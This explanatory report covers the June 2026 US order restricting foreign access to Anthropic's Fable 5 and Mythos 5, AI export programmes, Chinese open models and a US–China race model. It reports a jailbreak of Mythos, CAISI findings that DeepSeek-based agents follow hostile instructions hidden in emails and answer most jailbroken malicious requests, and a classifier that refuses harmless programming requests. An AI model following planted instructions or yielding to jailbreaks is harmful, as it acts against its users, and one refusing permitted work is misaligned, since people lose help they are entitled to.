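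A hosted model can be both a chokepoint and a panopticon, in Farrell and Newman's terms, because the company that runs it can refuse requests and also handles their contents. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate misuse. In June 2026 the US government used the chokepoint to restrict access to two named models.

### The order of 12 June 2026

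Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that could help an attacker break into computers. Mythos 5 has fewer of these limits, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders that had about 200 member organisations, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*.

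Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees because US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export".

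Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where a user is, but neither shows the user's nationality. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script tested his access every minute, lost Fable 5 at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. Open sessions ended with an error and new ones went to an older model, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

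### The evidence of danger

The letter did not explain the danger. An administration official gave the fullest account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (bypass its safeguards). The administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. It wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which the official thought might take a few weeks.

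Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. In its account of 30 June, the company conceded that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

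If those tests are right, foreigners could still get everything in the Amazon report elsewhere, despite the order. They are a company's tests of its own product, but the government has not published evidence against them. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department, examined the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is an even weaker explanation for the shutdown of Mythos 5, because the Glasswing partners already had the model with fewer safeguards.

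The government's better argument is that the next jailbreak might have been worse. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attack skills at once. Officials had just seen one bypass and could not know how much the next one would unlock, and they would have little time to react if the model was available to the whole world.

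Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company" and the Pentagon had blacklisted. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, sees the order as a hasty reaction using the only tool available. The short duration and American users' loss of access fit this explanation better than they fit a plan to coerce allies.

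### An uncertain legal basis

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters for chip sales to China, and it can send them privately, as Just Security explains. No government had to consult or notify an ally before the models became unavailable.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported cyber skills give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreigner in every country.

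The department also had to treat access to a model as an export. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order.

Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other models had the same capability and what would lead him to restore access. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether he had followed the interagency process that the law sets for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

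Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November chip rule also removed the Biden administration's listed control on model weights (the parameters). That control would have applied to copies of a model rather than to conversations with one. Without it, foreign customers have no published threshold for predicting the next letter.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In effect, the Commerce Department was now restricting access by employer instead of nationality. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure.

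The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with tests and a share of its computing power. International partners in Glasswing still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed widening access to Mythos 5.

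The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out.

### Selective release and bans on customers

Most restrictions on access cause less commotion, because the excluded customers never had the model. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The legal background to this request was an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government before a release. The order expressly avoids a licensing system, but Axios describes the result as an ad hoc licensing regime. Although the request was voluntary, OpenAI had good reason to agree, because Anthropic had just lost two models.

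Developers also restrict some abilities of models that anyone can use. Fable 5's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes in a program. They also block many requests that are probably innocent, to leave a margin for error. Fable 5 sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. A hospital's security team can therefore subscribe to the public model and still lack the function it most needs.

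Some companies exclude customers by ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported country. Under that rule, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company loses access, but a Chinese citizen working for a French bank does not. Suppliers can check ownership in company records when a customer signs up, so such a ban is much easier to apply than the order of 12 June. However, it can miss companies in which a Chinese investor has a minority stake but real influence, and it shuts out subsidiaries that pose no danger.

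### The dispute over distillation

American developers also have a commercial reason for such bans, because they want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation. Distillation is hard to detect, since each question may look like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek.

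In April the White House science office accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with American developers and to look for ways to hold those responsible to account. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation.

Both sides' arguments have some merit. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, considers it almost certain that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories used distillation to close much of the gap. But developers also routinely use distillation on their own models, and the number of exchanges is not a measure of how much a rival gained from them. The dispute is partly about contracts, since copying answers through false accounts breaks a supplier's terms even where no export law forbids it. Releasing a model only to vetted partners makes copying harder, which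 can serve both commercial interests and national security. An excluded government can't easily tell which of the two motivated the restriction.

### A government outside the circle

Hospitals and banks in a country without access to Mythos 5 still gain something from its use elsewhere. If an American partner uses the model to find a flaw in a common operating system, the manufacturer publishes a patch that a hospital anywhere can install. But attackers can study the patch to work out where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes three months to install it may be in more danger than before the patch came out.

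The benefit does not extend to software that only this country uses, such as a national health register or a bank's own payment system, because no organisation with Mythos 5 has a reason to examine it. The government can search the code with a weaker model or send it to a foreign organisation that has Mythos 5, which would then hold a list of the country's weak points.

Criminals and hostile states face fewer limits, because they can use stolen accounts and American orders don't restrict open-weight models that they run themselves. The excluded country is in most danger once such models match Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models' cyber skills lagged by four to seven months. If that lag also held for open-weight models, attackers would have a model comparable to Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027. The excluded country would have had only those four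 to seven months to find and repair the vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 could already find in June.

That is a pessimistic case. The European Commission was still asking for access to Mythos in July, but it already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. Anthropic's own tests also suggest that older models can find many ordinary software flaws. A country that has good engineers and installs updates promptly would be safer with a second-best model than a careless country would be with the best. Poorer countries are at the greatest disadvantage because they are short of engineers and have little to offer Washington in exchange for access.

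### Security against trust

The security case for restriction is strongest for models like Mythos 5, whose abilities go beyond what attackers can already get. A few months of limited release give defenders time to fix software before attackers get similar abilities. That benefit shrinks if allies are denied access, because companies in allied countries run much of the same software and attacks spread across borders. The security case is weakest for Fable 5, because the published evidence suggests its abilities were already widely available.

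The loss of access immediately damaged trust. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for AI could be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so any pilot had barely begun, but the complaint would have been much more serious a year later. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

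A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal. In its cybersecurity plan of 7 July, the Commission acknowledged that access to frontier capabilities often depends on opaque processes, according to Sevenard and Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The United Arab Emirates, a close partner of Washington in AI, asked to help set controls rather than have them imposed.

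The order has so far changed what governments want to build more than what companies buy. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that most European companies still put performance and productivity ahead of independence from American suppliers.

Reiners considers the fear of a "kill switch" exaggerated, because Washington can pressure allies in ways that would hurt American companies less. He still wants the United States to guarantee access, which would be an easy way to repair some of the damage. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to join Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI supply chains, but he did not get a guarantee. The best reason for refusing one is that it would limit Washington's freedom to act in a real emergency. But a guarantee could still let Washington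 restrict access in an emergency, as long as it required notice, a stated reason and a quick review. The June order offered allied governments none of these.

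## Exporting AI systems and giving away open models

The June 2026 order could hurt only people who already used Anthropic's models. A supplier needs customers before it can pressure them, so exports can be as much a source of power as export controls. *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, a July 2025 essay by Leicht, distinguishes three strategies. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon will guard it closely, while one that sees it as a commodity like oil will sell as much as it can. A government can also sell on conditions, so that buyers become allies and its rival loses the market.

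Washington now withholds some AI technology and shares some. China has less choice because it trails in both chips and models. It has little worth withholding, so it naturally competes by offering generous terms.

### The American export programme

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Commerce and State Departments to work with companies on "full-stack" export packages for allies, MeriTalk reported. The AI stack consists of the chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications needed to use AI. Executive Order 14320, signed the same month, created what became the American AI Exports Program. It was part of an effort to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", according to CyberScoop.

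A package comes from a consortium of companies under one "anchor member" and must include hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications for a particular use, such as education or health care. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* lists the other conditions. Commerce presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value is of US origin. Foreign companies may join unless they are in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Each proposal must name a target market and the foreign competition there. A proposal has a better chance where Washington could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

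Companies submitted 78 applications to the Commerce Department's AI export program by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, the same day that Johnson reported its new restrictions on chip exports. By then it was calling the program the American SI Exports Program. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which has been the administration's official name for AI since 2026 and does not imply superhuman ability. The 33 consortia have only 19 anchor companies, by the count in Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, because several companies lead more than one.

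*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one package on offer, from a consortium led by Salesforce, an American business-software company. The package runs on Salesforce's cloud system, uses its data-management software and lets customers run AI agents on Salesforce's own models or those of other developers. American commercial diplomats will offer such packages to foreign buyers from what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". A separate route, which accepts applications from 30 November, supports single deals in which the buyer wants only some of the layers.

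Selected groups may get introductions to foreign officials, faster export licence reviews and referrals for federal financing. The International Trade Administration's notice does not guarantee financing, licences or contracts. Companies selected in November were therefore listed in a catalogue but still had to find buyers.

Much of the financing would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), the federal agency that supports American exports with loans, guarantees and insurance. It has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* also lists the International Development Finance Corporation and the Trade and Development Agency as sources of finance. For AI exports, EXIM will count some foreign-made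 content towards the amount it can support. In EXIM's own example, this adds more than $80 million, or about a third, to that amount. This matters because American-designed chips are mostly made in Taiwan.

Several analysts doubt that these agencies can do the job well. *The U.S. Export-Import Bank Was Built for a Different Era* (Akhter, 2026) identifies five problems that limit EXIM as a tool of competition between great powers. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (Stanford FSI, 2026), a memo based partly on an expert workshop, suggests that public money does most good in strategically important places where private investors see too much risk. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A federal loan would probably make no difference to Microsoft's sale of cloud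 services to a German bank, for instance, but it could decide a sale in a country where commercial banks will not lend and a Chinese supplier offers credit.

### The Gulf deals

The most important agreements so far are in the Gulf, and Washington negotiated them separately, before it had selected any consortium. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House's summary of the deal, the Emirates promised in return to finance or build data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as their own, and to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of chips.

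Washington then approved chip exports in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. A five-gigawatt campus needs many times that number, so the Emirates have a strong reason to keep Washington satisfied until the campus has all its chips.

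The Emirati company G42 began removing Huawei hardware under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This was an unusually clear case of a buyer switching from Chinese to American suppliers, but few other countries could get the same terms. The Emirates could offer capital, land and cheap energy, all of which American companies need. Stanford FSI counts low-cost energy among the few sources of leverage that buyers have, but warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its suppliers look elsewhere.

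### What China offers

China exports AI mainly as open-weight models. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models or DeepSeek's and run them on their own machines, subject to the licence. Chinese officials point to these models when they argue that AI should be affordable for developing countries, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. The companies also have a commercial reason to publish their models, because a developer that is short of chips cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres but can gain users abroad who supply their own computing power.

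Free models can also create demand for other Chinese products. In 2026 DeepSeek released an open model built to run on Huawei's chips, according to The Deep Dive's *EXIM Board Set to Vote Thursday on ExportAI Initiative*. Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*. It can offer AI to the customers who buy its telecoms equipment and cloud services. But it makes too few AI chips to supply a programme as large as the American one, and Chinese developers need most of the chips it makes.

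President Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI community on 13 September 2026 at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Members would cooperate on developing and using large language models, and China would provide training. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists four related proposals, including a shared cloud platform and an alliance of engineers. In July, Xi had announced 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years.

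BRICS has not adopted the plan. Its joint declaration mentions neither the community nor the cloud platform, but it came out on a Saturday, the day before Xi presented the plan. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026), which reports both dates, takes the omission as a sign that members such as India and the Emirates have not fully embraced China's vision. The timing weakens that inference, though India does have reasons to hesitate, since it is paying for its own models and computing infrastructure. China can raise the plan again when it chairs the group in 2027.

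Chinese companies have no obligation to keep publishing their best models. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing was considering restrictions on Chinese models even as Xi promoted openness abroad. If companies stopped publishing, users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would soon fall behind newer ones.

### How widely people use Chinese models

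Downloads are the easiest measure of adoption. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed download records from Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Over the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads and American models for just under 16 percent. A download may come from a student who opens the model once or from an automated system that fetches the same file every night, and a single copy can serve a million people. Downloads therefore indicate which models interest developers but are a poor measure of how much anyone relies on them.

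Derivative models, which developers make by adapting existing models, are better evidence because making them takes work. Researchers at Stanford reported that 63 percent of the new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. However, many derivatives are never used.

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, can measure actual use. Its study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) found that Chinese open models averaged about 13 percent of weekly use over the year to late 2025 and reached nearly 30 percent in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models and switch between them, so the figure probably overstates Chinese use among large companies with direct contracts. The figure also excludes everyone who runs a downloaded model privately.

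DeepSeek's use varies greatly by region. In January 2026 Microsoft, which sells a competing assistant, estimated DeepSeek's share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. It also estimated that use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Belarusians, Cubans and Russians have limited access to American services, so their use of DeepSeek is weak evidence that they prefer it. In Africa, where American services are more widely available, price is a more likely explanation.

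All these figures predate most 2026 models. Even current figures would not show how dependent a country is on a supplier, because they would not measure how long the country would need to replace that supplier or what it would lose in the meantime.

### Lock-in at each layer

Lock-in means that changing suppliers is difficult or expensive. It is separate from the risk of suddenly losing access, and a product can have either problem without the other.

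| Layer | Main American offer | Main Chinese offer | Cost of switching | Risk of a sudden cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Nvidia chips | Huawei chips, in small numbers | High: new hardware and rewritten software | Low for installed chips, high for new orders |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei | High: data, security settings and staff skills | High |
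| Hosted models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Low to moderate: new tests and instructions | High |
| Open-weight models | Fewer leading models | Many leading models | Low to moderate: adaptations have to be redone | Very low for downloaded copies |
| Applications | Business software and agents | Mostly consumer apps | High: records and working routines | Depends on where they run |

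Suppose a tax office uses a hosted American model to summarise letters. A programmer can connect a different model in an afternoon, and a few weeks of testing will show whether it works as well. If the same office has put its records, staff accounts and automated decisions into one company's application, switching could take years. This gives sellers a commercial reason to offer whole packages, because a buyer that takes every layer from one consortium has more to replace than one that takes only the model.

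In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht ranks three risks to AI importers by severity. A supplier may raise its prices, which buyers can guard against by using software that works with several models. It may also reduce supply, for example to free computing power for its own training runs. This is harder to guard against because AI can't be stockpiled like oil, but buyers can spread their use across providers in different places. A complete cut-off is the least likely and most serious risk. To prepare for it, Leicht proposes secure domestic data centres for essential government work and a second-best developer in an allied country.

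Open models protect against the first and last of these risks if the user has chips to run them on, but they do not provide the strongest capabilities. Leicht considers them an unreliable route to frontier AI because they are usually a generation behind and the developer must be willing to publish the next one. How much this matters depends on the task. A six-month-old model can translate school materials well, but it may not be able to defend a bank against an attacker with a newer one. Stanford FSI describes the choice between frontier systems and "good enough" AI as critical for national plans and often unresolved.

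### Political content and security

A model also reflects its developer's choices about what to answer and how. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran downloaded copies on its own servers, so the slant came from the models themselves, not from a filter in DeepSeek's app. But CAISI tested only for Chinese narratives, so its evaluation could not detect an American slant.

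The security results were also poor. AI agents can come across hostile instructions, such as text hidden in an email, that tell them to do something their user never asked for. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on the American models. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These weaknesses are serious but not necessarily deliberate, since DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training.

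CrowdStrike, an American security company, found security flaws in about 19 percent of the code that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote when requests contained no political reference. The figure rose to about 27 percent when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause but suggested that the effect was an accidental result of training the model to follow the party line.

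American models have political leanings too. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, most of them American, and most of the answers were left of centre. The questions concerned Western politics, and a chatbot's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it writes in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al.) instead asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. Western and Chinese models differed in which figures they presented favourably, and Western models also differed from one another.

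These studies use different scales, so they cannot show which country's models are more slanted, but the sources of the slant differ. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", whereas most of the slant in American models appears to come from training data and company decisions. But the US government has also started to use its influence. A July 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, and developers may offer foreign customers the same models.

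Users can correct an open model more easily than a hosted one. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result. A ministry with a few good engineers could do the same, but most users will use the model as released.

### Research partners

Scientists form research partnerships long before their countries choose an AI supplier. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. Large countries produce more joint papers simply because of their size, so the study compares each pair's joint papers and citations with the number that their overall activity would predict. In 2021, for example, Tunisian researchers wrote 52 papers with French colleagues and Italian researchers wrote 198, but papers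 with France made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's international papers and about 5 percent of Italy's.

On this measure, the United States and China have moved apart since 2000. Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. A larger group, including Brazil and Russia, has moved closer to China alone. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have also moved away from the United States.

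Between 2017 and 2021 the United States still had significantly strong ties with more countries than China did, 46 compared with 17. China's were mostly with neighbours or long-standing partners such as Pakistan. India's tie with the United States had weakened, but the two still worked together more than India's output would predict. Some of the labels are uncertain, since Australia and Spain converge with both powers in one part of the analysis and with China alone in another.

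The data end before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so they cannot show how researchers responded to either. They also do not reliably indicate political loyalty. Taiwan and South Korea, for example, are in the group that moved towards China, yet their companies are central to the American chip supply chain.

### Whether the supplier sets the rules

American officials want their AI exports to spread American rules. The International Trade Administration hopes that the next generation of AI infrastructure will be built on "American technology, standards, and values". According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, the government's help for exporters may include dissuading other countries from burdensome regulation. China has similar hopes. Xi's BRICS proposals include both help with smart factories and common standards for those factories, and the alliance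 of engineers would recognise its members' professional standards.

The Gulf deals are the best evidence that exporting AI can spread a supplier's rules, since the Emirates agreed to change their regulations to get chips. But those regulations protect the supplier's technology from diversion. They don't cover how an Emirati hospital may use AI or whom a patient can sue when it makes a mistake, and a supplier would find it much harder to write laws like those for a buyer than to attach conditions to a sale.

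The EU is the clearest counterexample. It buys most of its frontier AI from American companies, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict models' access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Chinese developers cannot avoid these powers by giving their models away, because the EU's exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose a systemic risk. The EU can impose these rules because suppliers do not want to lose its market. A small country with only one affordable supplier has less bargaining power, and may have to accept that supplier's terms of service as its main AI rules until it passes its own law.

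## Military rivalry and the US–China agreements on AI risk

Exports give a supplier influence over its customers, and a lead in AI could also shift the military balance between the United States and China. Nobody knows whether it would, but a government worried about its defences may act before it finds out.

### How a lead could become military power

Armed forces already use AI to recognise objects in drone images, sort intelligence and assess threats, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The main benefit is speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before an opponent does.

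A lead in AI models helps most directly in cyber operations. If the British estimate is right and Chinese models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, an American agency with a new model might have about that long to exploit flaws that Chinese defenders could not find with their own models. Intelligence agencies would gain too, because they collect far more text, speech and images than their analysts can study.

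Weapons change more slowly than AI models. A better model may help engineers design a missile, but factories still have to build it and soldiers have to learn to use it, so a lead of six to nine months would matter little. It would matter much more if AI took over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning of those who expect this, which it calls the dominance doctrine. They argue that once AI systems do most AI research, human researchers no longer limit its pace, and even a small lead keeps growing. In their view, the leader then uses its systems to develop missile defences, drone swarms and cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Eventually it can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself, which strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

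Nuclear retaliation is the main obstacle to gaining a decisive military advantage from AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. If a country has 200 nuclear warheads and an AI-assisted attack destroys or intercepts 98 percent of them, four still reach their targets. The attack would also have to work the first time, since nobody can rehearse it against the real enemy. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible.

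A government that expects a rival to gain the power to destroy it may start a war while it still can, or cut corners on safety to keep up. The fact that private companies build the AI models does little to reassure it. When AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

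### A two-player model of the race

Game theory can show why two governments might race even if both would be better off if neither did. In the table below, each government chooses whether to restrain its AI development or to race. The numbers are invented. Higher numbers are better, and the first number in each cell is the American result.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1 − a, 4 − a |
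| **United States races** | 4 − a, 1 − a | 2 − 2a, 2 − 2a |

The letter a stands for the expected loss that one racer imposes on each side, for example through an accident with a poorly tested system. It equals the added probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage to each side. If each side would lose 20 points in a disaster and each racer makes one 4 percentage points more likely, a is 0.8. At 6 percentage points, a is 1.2.

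The American gain from racing instead of restraining is the same whatever China does:

If China restrains: (4 − a) − 3 = 1 − a

If China races: (2 − 2a) − (1 − a) = 1 − a

Racing is therefore the better choice for the United States, and by symmetry for China, when a is below 1, and restraint is better when a is above 1. At 0.8, both race and get 0.4 points each, although each would have had 3 if both had restrained. Each country weighs its own gain and loss from racing but ignores the 2 + a points that the other side loses as a result.

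In a single round, inspectors would not change this result, because a government scores higher by racing even if its rival is certain to restrain. Verification helps when the choice repeats, since each government can then promise to restrain for as long as the other does. If a = 0.5 and there are ten rounds, a cheater gains half a point in each round until the other side notices. After that, both race, and the cheater gets 1 point per round instead of 3. The cheater comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight rounds, so even slow inspections would deter it.

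That argument fails if the first round or two decide the outcome. Suppose both governments believe that racing alone would bring a decisive advantage, worth 10 to the winner and −5 to the loser before subtracting a. Racing is then the better choice whenever a is below 7, and inspectors would have to catch a cheater before it won. The belief has this effect even if no such advantage is possible.

Amadori and colleagues describe two other doctrines, which amount to different guesses about *a* and the prize for racing alone. Nobody can measure either today. People who expect humanity to lose control of superhuman AI think *a* is enormous. Those who expect AI to replace many workers without upsetting the military balance think the prize for racing alone is only modest.

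The table also treats the two countries as equals, although the United States has far more compute and better models. It treats each country as a single player, although American companies also race against one another, and one that holds back may lose customers to another. Governments can also mix the two choices, for instance by building data centres quickly while testing models thoroughly. The table leaves out other countries, which would share the loss from a disaster without having had a say.

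Finally, the two governments may disagree about the value of *a*. If Washington puts it at 0.5 and Beijing at 1.5, the United States races and China restrains itself. China then has no move in the table that would stop the race it fears.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The more worried government could make such a move by threatening sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return.

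Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a state saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superhuman AI, it would disable the rival's project. It could begin with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Each state would know that its own project was just as vulnerable, so neither would make the attempt. In their view, this already roughly describes the situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres away from cities and work towards inspections.

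In the table, such a threat lowers the value of racing alone. If we ignore the shared loss and assume that a sabotaged racer gets 1 point instead of 4, a one-in-three chance of sabotage reduces the expected value of racing alone to 3, the same as restraint. Any higher chance makes restraint better.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would have to strike first, to prevent something that might never happen, and bombing a data centre in Tennessee would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

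Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raised a more practical difficulty in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies may miss a real breakthrough or report one that has not happened, and a false alarm could cause the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. Satellite images show how large Colossus 2 is, for example, but not what its chips are computing, and a better algorithm may need no new building.

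Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers save copies of a model during training, so an attack on one run may set them back only weeks. A government that expects attacks can spread its chips over many sites or put them underground, which would weaken the threat of sabotage and further alarm its rivals.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that states cannot trust rivals not to use superhuman AI against them, which would leave threats as the only protection. Analysts disagree about how likely states are to carry out such threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* is at the high end of the estimates of preventive conflict that Patell and Guest compare. The proposal is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm, because the plan depends on governments judging each other's progress correctly.

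### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest question the assumption that states cannot build trust. They examine a strategy they call restraint, in which the United States shows that it would not threaten another country's survival even if US AI made that easy. The United States would not have to slow its AI development under this strategy.

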